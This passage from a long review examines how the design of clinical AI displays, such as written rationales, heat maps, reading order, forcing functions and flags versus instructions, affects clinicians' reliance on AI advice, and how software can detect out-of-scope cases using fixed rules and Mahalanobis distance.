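The bare answer improved their accuracy most, by 25.8 points, and the written rationale improved it least, by 17.7 points. Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two formats runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare answer to 4.4 points in favour of the rationale. The results rule out a large advantage for the rationale in this task, but they do not show whether it did any harm.

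Wrong advice hardly changed physicians' accuracy in any format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. A low baseline is a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. If physicians would have gotten only about one case in nine right on their own, wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much, even if they believed all of it. Lay people started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

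To account for the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if the only cases they got right were ones the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

This measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. Suppose a physician has an 11.5% chance of being right about any case and ignores the AI on the two cases it gets wrong. She will be wrong about both 78% of the time, and could then be classed as deferential without having followed any bad advice. People who know less are also more likely to fail the hard cases, so we would expect participants classed as deferential to have done worse before they saw the AI. Because the physicians typed their answers, a better measure would be how often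 they entered the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The physicians may really be more resistant. Xu argues that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Physicians' confidence also tracked their accuracy better with the rationale, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This helps because a physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist. Among lay people, the rationale made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

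### When the text comes first

Half of the participants in Xu's study answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answers. The other half saw the advice straight away. It disappeared after they answered, and they could then reconsider.

Physicians were more deferential when they saw the AI's advice first, especially if it came with a rationale. In that format, seeing the advice first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the protection that expertise offers. Among lay people, the share rose by an average of 8.4 points across the four formats, but these increases were not statistically significant.

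The physicians' 19-point difference also calls for some caution. The 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19 people, so the difference amounts to three or four people per group, on a measure that already has problems. The physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 9.1 points worse to 5.0 points better when the AI came first.

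Xu's team recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis and helped little afterwards. Both could be right. A physician who has no idea what a rash is has no useful first answer of her own, and she may gain a lot from a suggestion she wouldn't have thought of.

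### Long rationales that helped radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence against the idea that long rationales are bad for clinicians. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of three formats of GPT-4 advice or to no AI. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and entered each diagnosis as free text. The "standard" format was a short answer with little explanation. A second format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a comment on each. The third gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

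| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnosis followed when the explanation was also wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point improvement was statistically significant. Length alone can't explain how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The list and the step-by-step reasons were similar in length, but radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list. They followed it about as often with 189 words of step-by-step reasons as with a 63-word answer.

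Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a radiologist can find where step-by-step reasoning goes wrong, while a list of five diagnoses seems complete and discourages her from thinking of a sixth. For the woman with the eye melanoma, the list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer, and didn't include melanoma, so a radiologist who chose from the list would have been wrong.

However, the formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right and which patients it got wrong. It made four errors with step-by-step reasons, five with the short answer and seven with the list. Some wrong diagnoses are much easier to reject than others, so the gap between 30% and 80% may partly reflect which patients GPT-4 got wrong. When the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did best. When they kept only the patients for whom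 GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format showed no significant advantage. They reasonably object that this analysis excludes the patients for whom the advice made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases in which to detect an effect.

They also adjusted for the length of the text and the time people took. The step-by-step group was still 4.6 points ahead of the group without AI, and the list group was 4.8 points behind. The adjustment can only partly separate the effect of format from that of length, because texts in the short-answer format were nearly all short and those in the other two formats were nearly all long.

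The results seem to conflict with Xu's, where text helped physicians least, but the tasks differed in a way that could matter. Spitzer's radiologists could check the reasons against a written history and images from their own specialty. Xu's physicians had a photograph of a rash and, judging by their unaided accuracy, little ability to check the text against it. Xu's comparison also better isolates the effect of the explanation, since the underlying classifier was the same whichever explanation people saw.

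### Trials with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The trial, which NEJM Clinician summarises in *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, included 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers deliberately inserted clinically important mistakes into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, while the other group's suggestions were free of errors.

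About 70% of the participants consulted the AI's advice, and those exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the comparison group, which had correct advice. This is good evidence that physicians trained in AI can still be misled by wrong advice, even when they choose whether to ask for it. The trial doesn't measure how much worse they did than they would have done unaided, because neither group worked without advice. Both groups also received fluent text, so the trial can't show whether a wrong answer alone would have done less harm.

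In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an explanation on the screen throughout and varied its layout and how often the AI was wrong. Twenty-two physicians each diagnosed lung conditions in 40 patients, using a conversational AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. They had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before the AI gave its answer.

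Layout made no significant difference to accuracy, which was between 95.5% and 97.3% in every format. With only three answer choices and scores this high, there was little room for a difference. Even with the less reliable AI, the physicians were right 95.5% of the time. They may have known the answers already, or the 90 seconds beforehand may have protected them.

The layouts did affect how hard the work felt and how long it took. Physicians reported the least mental effort with the decision tree and took longest with the flowchart, averaging 106 seconds compared with 88 for the table. They trusted highlighted text most, giving it 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.0 for the table, and it was the most popular layout. Several said they knew the format from other conversational AI. As with Kayser's participants, their preference for text was not evidence that it improved their decisions.

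### What researchers know about length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports the most direct test of length. People read a language model's answers, with explanations that varied in length and degree of certainty, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

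People's confidence also depended on wording. They were least confident in answers whose explanations included "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model expressed no doubt. This suggests that having the model state its doubt could solve part of the problem, provided that the stated doubt matches its accuracy. A long rationale that expresses uncertainty may mislead people less than a short one that doesn't.

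The participants were not clinicians working from a patient's records. The longer explanations also contained additional information, even if it didn't help people spot wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding. It does show that longer explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement, which is the essential part of the claim about long rationales.

None of the clinical experiments compared a longer rationale with a shorter one containing the same facts, so the claim that the longer one misleads clinicians more remains untested. Kayser and Xu compared text with other kinds of explanation, Spitzer's long formats differed from the short one in much more than length, and Chu changed the layout. There is better evidence that adding fluent text can make some clinicians accept more wrong advice, mainly from Kayser's participants, who were students and doctors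 without specialist training. Spitzer's results suggest that a well-organised rationale can have the opposite effect on specialists.

These experiments also measured whether people accepted the AI's advice, not whether the text made them give less weight to other evidence. The dilution effect would predict that it does, but nobody tested this by varying other evidence, such as a line of small print or a blood test result, with and without a rationale beside it.

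Written rationales take time to read, whether or not they persuade the reader. Kayser's participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film with the suggestion alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a rationale and 43.1 with both. Adding a rationale to the suggestion took nearly seven more seconds per film, or about six minutes over 50 films. Participants spent no longer on explanations that contained more errors, so they seem to have used the extra time to read the explanations rather than to check whether they were true.

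## Changing the order and amount of what is shown

Developers can change a display without changing the model behind it. They can hide the word "pneumonia" until the emergency doctor has recorded her own reading, put the paragraph of reasons behind a button, or replace the red patch with a thin outline. Each change targets a problem such as anchoring or distraction, but it can also slow reading or lead doctors to ignore more good advice.

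### Reading the image first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, saw an AI's output. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked a button to see the AI's output and could revise their answers.

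| | AI shown at once | AI shown after own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

The radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy are small compared with their margins of error. If they are real, showing the AI's output from the start gives higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right on more than two-thirds of findings, and this AI was right on 94%.

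Across all findings, accuracy was 91% when the AI output was shown at once and 90% when it was shown afterwards. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

The red triangles provide a more sensitive test, because a finding that scores 59% and one that scores 60% have almost the same evidence behind them, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's output, the figures were 25% and 40%.

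The second group rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of their 15-point rise probably reflects differences between the findings. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, which is a better estimate of the triangle's effect. Fogliato and colleagues found the same difference in a regression that adjusts for the AI's score. Moving the cut-off could therefore change what radiologists report, even if the model stayed the same.

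Nearly all the extra agreement concerned findings that weren't urgent. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the AI's output immediately and 65% if they read the image first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results. The radiologists had only one image of each dog, with no clinical history, and knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

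### Time, first impressions and search

Veterinary radiologists who read first spent about as long on each image as the other group, an average of about 190 seconds, which surprised the researchers. However, the fastest participant averaged little more than a minute and the slowest over six, so a study of 19 people could easily miss a modest difference. Those who read first also felt less strongly that the AI had made them faster, giving it an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

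A more serious objection is that doctors may anchor on their own first answer. The radiologists who read first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they probably kept many wrong answers. They often spent little time on its output. Reopening a case takes effort, and they had already worked through all 33 findings.

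Doctors don't always stick to their first answer. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, altered advice led radiologists to abandon a correct first impression in about a third of cases when they had no heat map. Those radiologists had to choose between neighbouring categories that are easy to confuse, whereas Fogliato's had to revise an answer about whether a finding was present. Reading the image before seeing the advice may therefore offer little protection in close calls and make doctors too reluctant to change their answers elsewhere.

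Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI's output immediately but asking radiologists for a written reason when they reject a confident answer about a critical finding. This would make them think about the disagreement. It would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, which could increase overreliance. A fairer rule would also require a reason in some cases when they agree.

Seeing the AI's output at once had one advantage for cautious readers. When radiologists who saw it at once reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% among those who had first read without it. The missing flag seems to have prompted them to check. The rates varied a lot between individuals, and some never asked for a second opinion.

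When doctors read first, the AI also can't guide their initial search. This matters most for things they wouldn't have looked for, and several of the veterinary radiologists said the AI had helped them most with minor or incidental findings. Doctors do still see the AI's mark later, and in the earlier experiment with delayed prompts, people who first searched mammograms on their own missed fewer cancers. But a doctor who doesn't know what she is looking at may need the suggestion sooner. Xu's physicians deferred more to the advice when it came first, but were about equally accurate in either order.

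### Making people decide, wait or ask

Recording an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of these functions in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

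In the ordinary versions, the advice and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. One forcing version asked participants to decide first. Another made them wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The third showed the advice and explanation only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Ordinary versions | Forcing versions |
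|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing versions reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people given none. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide before they see the advice over making them wait for it or ask for it.

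The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the total in the bottom row by nearly five points, but the total rose by only one. This implies that the forcing versions lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. If the same differences held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be about four points higher with the ordinary versions.

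Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. This finding rests on a correlation in which the more people liked and trusted a version, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Cause and effect could run the other way, because someone who catches the AI making mistakes has good reason to like it less. Participants' average wish to use the system did not differ significantly between the ordinary versions (3.78 on a five-point scale) and the forcing ones (3.62), but they did find the forcing versions significantly more complex.

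The benefit also varied between people. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy demanding mental work and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing functions may mostly help people who already do well.

It is hard to predict whether an emergency doctor would use a 30-second wait to study the film or to answer a phone call. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using forcing functions only on the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This requires software that can detect when its own answer is doubtful or the case is unsuitable.

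### What ophthalmologists thought of three remedies

Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, asked doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark about such interruptions. Ophthalmologists there screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Since 2018 they have had an AI that looks for two signs of it, bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. It outlines each one in black and colours the edges of the photograph green, yellow or red depending on how many it finds.

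The researchers interviewed seven ophthalmologists and watched three of them at work. When every photograph was green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. With ten photographs per patient, that saves about 100 seconds. But green means only that the AI found neither of its two signs. One doctor recalled a green photograph that contained a large tumour, which the AI doesn't look for. Two others weren't sure what some or all of the colours stood for.

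Bach and colleagues then built a prototype that combined three remedies for anchoring and showed it to six ophthalmologists:

- **Hear the story first:** the AI's marks stay hidden until the doctor has entered a diagnosis.
- **Decision justification:** a doctor who finds an abnormality writes down her reasons before she sees the AI's assessment.
- **Consider the opposite:** if the doctor finds nothing and the AI finds something, the software shows her its finding and lets her look again.

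Three of the six believed the remedies would make them more accurate but slower. The other three couldn't imagine their diagnoses becoming more accurate. Two objected to losing the colours, which let them see at a glance which patients were probably healthy. The other four didn't mind, mostly because they ignored the AI or already looked at the plain photographs first. All six worried about the time it would take to write justifications, especially since they already recorded their findings in the patient's notes.

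Four of the six thought that "consider the opposite" would do the most to keep them from missing something. It should also take less time than the other two because it interrupts the doctor only when she and the AI disagree. Some disliked software checking their work, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. He said he would accept correction from a much better AI.

These are opinions about a prototype, and Bach and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the doctors who expected no improvement could be wrong. Their objection about time is stronger, because much of the hospital's gain from the AI came from the seconds saved on green photographs, and hiding the colours would lose those seconds. A busy screening clinic might reasonably accept a small risk of anchoring to keep them.

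Bach and colleagues suggest turning the remedies on from time to time instead of constantly. One of the ophthalmologists liked this idea because it would help him stay alert. If the software hid the AI's marks for one patient in ten, the clinic would lose only about a tenth of the time saved. It would also collect a steady sample of unaided readings, which hospitals usually lack, and could use them to measure over- and underreliance.

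### Explanations on request, shorter text and plainer marks

A developer can also show the AI's answer and put the explanation behind a button. The red patch then can't draw the emergency doctor's eye before she has looked at the film, and she doesn't have to read a paragraph she doesn't want. Buçinca's study didn't test this arrangement, because its button hid both the advice and the explanation.

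Putting explanations behind a button may not reduce exposure much. In the online mammography experiment with optional heat maps, radiologists usually opened them. Doctors may also open an explanation when they are unsure and skip it when the answer looks plausible. A doctor who has already accepted "pneumonia" may never see that the patch is over the man's shoulder.

As a compromise, the screen could first show a short explanation, such as "Dense area, lower right lung", and keep the rest one click away. Reading a rationale took Kayser's participants nearly seven seconds per film, so a shorter one should save most of that time. None of the experiments described here compared this design with the long explanation alone, so its effect on decisions is unknown.

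Replacing a heat map with an outline keeps the location and removes the colour. This may lead doctors to miss some abnormalities, since Hong's trainees found slightly fewer with outlines than with heat maps. An outline also isn't enough if colour remains elsewhere. At the clinic in Aalborg, the software already outlined the signs of disease in plain black, but the coloured edges of the photographs changed how long doctors looked.

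### Images to compare instead of reasons to believe

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried a display that shows the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays from other patients whose doctors had confirmed that diagnosis. The doctor compares them with her own patient's film and judges whether they show the same disease. This lets her check the diagnosis against images instead of being asked to accept a rationale's description of the film.

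The researchers recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four formats, choosing each diagnosis from a list of 14 options. In the heat map format, the physicians could choose whether to view the map. The researchers picked the X-rays so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them.

| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | All films (calculated) |
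|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and optional heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues report the highest "overall" accuracy, 70%, for the comparison images, but that figure covers only the films on which the AI was right. Across all the films, physicians shown the comparison images scored about 55%, three points more than with the diagnosis alone. That difference is much smaller than the margins of error.

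Comparison images were supposed to help doctors verify the AI's answer, so the "AI wrong" column matters most. It shows no improvement over giving the diagnosis alone. It doesn't show any harm from wrong advice either, but these films were so difficult that physicians without AI got only 24% of them right. Their accuracy could not fall much further, which was also true of Xu's physicians, who worked from photographs of rashes.

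Some results for smaller groups look better. When the AI was right, radiologists scored about 65% with comparison images, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heat map. Physicians with little confidence in their answers were right about 30% of the time with the images and about 15% with the diagnosis alone. But the radiologists' figures come from only about 50 readings per format, so a few lucky answers could explain the difference.

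This method can make a wrong diagnosis look right, because the software retrieves cases that match the AI's answer. If the AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, the doctor sees four real cases of pneumonia, and a cloudy lung in heart failure may look quite like them. When the AI was wrong, Xu's lay participants also did slightly worse with similar images than with the answer alone. Solomon and colleagues did not test showing two cases of pneumonia and two of heart failure, but this might work better because the doctor would have to decide which pair the man's film resembles.

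### A flag instead of an instruction

The advice can also be worded as an instruction or as a finding. "Start antibiotics" tells the emergency doctor what to do, while "signs of pneumonia" describes what the AI found and leaves the choice of treatment to her. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared how these two styles affected 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians.

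Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and they were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants decided without AI, while others got advice from a language model that the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

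The advice came either as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a flag for risk of violence. Without AI, clinicians showed no significant bias. With instructions from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for others. With flags from the same model, neither difference was significant.

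The next table shows how much the AI's suggestion to call the police, in either style, multiplied the odds that people did so. A value of 1 means no influence.

| | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |

Flags from the biased model had no detectable influence on anyone, and the difference between flags and instructions is too large to attribute to chance. But flags from the unbiased model also had less influence than instructions, and they had no significant influence on people who weren't clinicians. If a hospital switches from instructions to flags, its staff will probably ignore some good advice as well as bad.

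The clinicians seem to have been more selective, since they gave some weight to flags from the unbiased model and none to flags from the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended calling the police so often.

The two styles differed in how often advice appeared as well as in wording. An instruction appeared with every call, recommending either the police or medical help, while a flag appeared only when the AI detected a risk of violence. Some of the flags' benefit could therefore come from showing less advice. To separate this effect from that of the wording, researchers could add a version that shows the message "no sign of violence" on the other calls.

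*Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility and AI decision support, points out that a description isn't neutral either. Somebody chose to have the hotline software flag violence and not, say, the risk of suicide. The description "signs of pneumonia" may likewise steer the emergency doctor away from considering heart failure, even though it leaves the treatment to her.

### What jurors make of the order

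Hospitals may choose a workflow for legal as well as clinical reasons. Michael Bernstein, who led the earlier experiment with sham AI results on chest X-rays, also worked with a team on an experiment about how the order of reading affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint, describes that second experiment. According to Penn State, the study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

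The researchers asked 282 people to imagine a malpractice case. A 50-year-old arrives in an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain CT. An AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concludes that there is no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

Half of the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The other half learned that the same radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. Nearly 75% of the first group (106 of 142) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of the second (74 of 140). This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

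The radiologist's mistake and the resulting harm were the same in both versions. The participants were apparently judging the care taken, and an independent first reading looked more careful. But a radiologist who records "no bleeding", sees a correct flag and keeps the original answer may be anchored on that answer. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who read first very rarely changed their minds. Jurors may therefore be more lenient towards a workflow that makes this error more likely.

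The law can also influence individual decisions. A radiologist who reads once and knows that jurors will blame her for overruling a correct flag has a reason to accept flags she doubts. If reading twice protects her, she can reject a false alarm with less fear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' view that a second reading may take longer but should in theory reduce anchoring and automation bias. The jury experiment tested neither effect.

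Reading twice also creates a record, which can show that the doctor looked carefully before she saw the AI's answer, or that she had the right diagnosis and dropped it. If a hospital wants the legal protection more than the extra care, its doctors might type "normal" in two seconds to make the AI's answer appear. The first reading would then be useless to patients, though a jury might still take it as evidence of care unless someone checked the times.

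The experiment used one written case, whereas real jurors would hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and then discuss the case together. AJMC (2026), a health care news site, notes that it is unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality. That matters because a doctor who follows the AI's wrong all-clear makes the opposite mistake from the radiologist in the written case.

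### Benefits and costs side by side

| Change to the display | Problem it targets | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reads first | Anchoring on the AI | Less agreement with the AI, right or wrong; similar accuracy (Fogliato and colleagues) | More good advice ignored; AI seems less useful; may lose time saved on easy cases |
| Decide, wait or ask before advice | Accepting advice without thinking | Overreliance down from 64% to 48% among lay people (Buçinca and colleagues) | More complex to use; probably less accurate when the AI is right |
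| AI's finding shown if the doctor found nothing | Missed abnormalities | Four of six ophthalmologists thought it the most helpful remedy; accuracy not measured (Bach and colleagues) | Interruptions; doctors feel checked |
| Explanation on request | Visual salience, reading time | Radiologists opened 83% of optional heat maps; no clear gain in accuracy | Doctor may not open an explanation that would reveal an error |
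| Short text before long | Reading time | No direct test in these experiments | Useful details may go unread |
| Outline instead of colour | Visual salience | Trainees found 63.9% of abnormalities, against 66.8% with heat maps (Hong and colleagues) | Possibly more missed abnormalities |
| Comparison images | Reasons the doctor can't check | 69% against 64% with the AI right, 27% for both with it wrong (Solomon and colleagues) | Wrong advice comes with real examples of the wrong disease |
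| Flag instead of instruction | Deference to the AI | Biased advice lost its detectable influence (Adam and colleagues) | Good advice has less influence too |

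## Detecting out-of-scope cases and warning about them

Software that interrupts doctors only when an interruption is likely to help has to identify those cases. Some are out-of-scope cases, meaning patients, images or questions outside the conditions for which developers built and tested the system.

The emergency doctor's software covers portable X-rays, although it is less accurate on them. But suppose surgeons removed the man's right lung ten years ago, and fluid has since filled the space, which now looks white on an X-ray. The training images included nobody like him, yet the screen may still show "pneumonia, 94%".

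### Why the software still answers

A classifier runs the same calculations on any image it receives and converts the resulting score into a percentage. It usually doesn't compare the image with its training images, so a pneumonia classifier would give a percentage even for an X-ray of a knee. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

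The confidence percentage may also be high for an out-of-scope case. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) analyzed a common type of network that replaces negative values with zero between layers. They proved that as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, the network's confidence in one of its answers approaches 100%. Far enough out, the score for each answer changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. In a network with two possible answers, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, 5 gives 99.3%, and 10 gives 99.995%.

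The proof doesn't apply directly to X-rays, because pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. But Hein and colleagues cite reports of networks giving high confidence to unsuitable images, including in a medical diagnosis task. They reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence on images of random noise. Without a measure like this, developers can't rely on low confidence to identify out-of-scope cases. Calibration doesn't solve the problem, because developers calibrate a model on cases within its scope.

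The explanations look normal too, since a rescaled heat map will usually still have a red area and a text generator will still produce a rationale for the label it receives. The man with one lung could therefore get a red patch over the white area and an accurate paragraph about increased density.

### Checking a case against fixed rules

The simplest way to catch such cases is to compare each one with the system's intended use before showing an answer. These are typical rules for a chest X-ray tool:

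| Rule | Source of the information | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is old enough | Age stored with the image | The stored age is wrong or missing |
| Image is a frontal view | Image label, or a second AI model | The label is wrong, or the model misreads the image |
| Scanner is a supported model | Scanner name stored with the image | The scanner is supported but faulty |
| No inputs are missing | Laboratory results and vital signs | A result is present but a day old |
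| No earlier lung surgery | Patient's records | Another hospital did the operation |

The *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024) shows how one marketed product applies rules like these. The software looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays of patients aged 16 or over, and needs at least one frontal image. It reads the patient's age from data stored with the image. If the patient is too young, the doctor gets an error code with an explanation. A separate AI model checks that the image is a chest X-ray and includes a frontal view.

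That model can also be wrong. The guide warns that in rare cases it will fail to recognise a chest X-ray. The opposite error must also be possible, since hospitals can enable a button for reporting that the software analysed an image that is not a chest X-ray.

The product can also add its results to the patient's file as an extra set of images. This set doesn't appear if the X-ray is out of scope, if the software is still processing it, or if the software has lost its connection. When the software has analysed an X-ray and found nothing, the set appears with the message "No AI findings detected". A doctor in a hurry could mistake a missing set for that message, and treat an X-ray that the software never analysed as normal.

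IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, has narrower rules. The US Food and Drug Administration's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* specifies a single camera for it and warns that it doesn't detect other eye diseases. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, it is for adults with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and it gives one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or, when the images are too poor for either answer, insufficient quality.

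Fixed rules are easy to explain and test, but they catch only problems that someone anticipated and that the software has data about. A sharp photograph from the right camera would pass all of IDx-DR's rules even if it showed a tumour, like the one in the green photograph at Aalborg.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Statistical detection doesn't require anyone to list the problems in advance. Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Developers can record the features of the training images and then measure how unusual a new image's features are. A common measure, which *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) applies to scans of the liver, is the Mahalanobis distance, D:

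D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features and μ is the average list for the training images. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works, and multiplying by the inverse matrix, Σ⁻¹, in effect divides by the normal variation. D therefore measures how far a case is from the average, in units of how much cases normally differ.

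Suppose the only features were a patient's height and lung height, with a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of about 4.4. A patient who is two above in height but two below in lung height has a D² of 40. Each measurement is equally unusual in both patients, but the second patient's D² is much higher because tall people rarely have short lungs.

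The developer then chooses a threshold, for example by measuring D² for a fresh set of ordinary patients and picking the value that 95% of them fall below. If height and lung height follow bell curves, that value is about 6, so the tall patient with short lungs gets a warning and the one with long lungs doesn't. This method sets the false alarm rate at 5%. A real network has far more than two features, so researchers often average groups of them before calculating the distance.

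The man with one lung might well get a warning, because half of his chest looks unlike the training images. It is harder to detect a disease the model wasn't trained on when the image looks familiar. If a model was trained only on pneumonia and heart failure, a tumour that forms a hazy patch may produce features very similar to those of pneumonia. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports that Mahalanobis methods tend to do well when the setting of an image changes and poorly when the image shows a new category of disease. It also cites a comparison in which these methods were much worse at detecting new categories in chest X-rays than in ordinary photographs.

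A fair test therefore has to use diseases that are absent from the detector's training data. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) does this by setting aside skin conditions with too few examples and dividing them so that no condition appears in both training and testing. A detection rate measured only on photographs of cats or X-rays of knees is weak evidence of how well a detector identifies rare diseases.

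The distance also depends on where in the network the developer measures it. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) added artificial marks to medical images and found that the best layer for detecting them changed with the type of mark. A developer could combine several detectors, but each produces its own false alarms.

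### One correct warning in three

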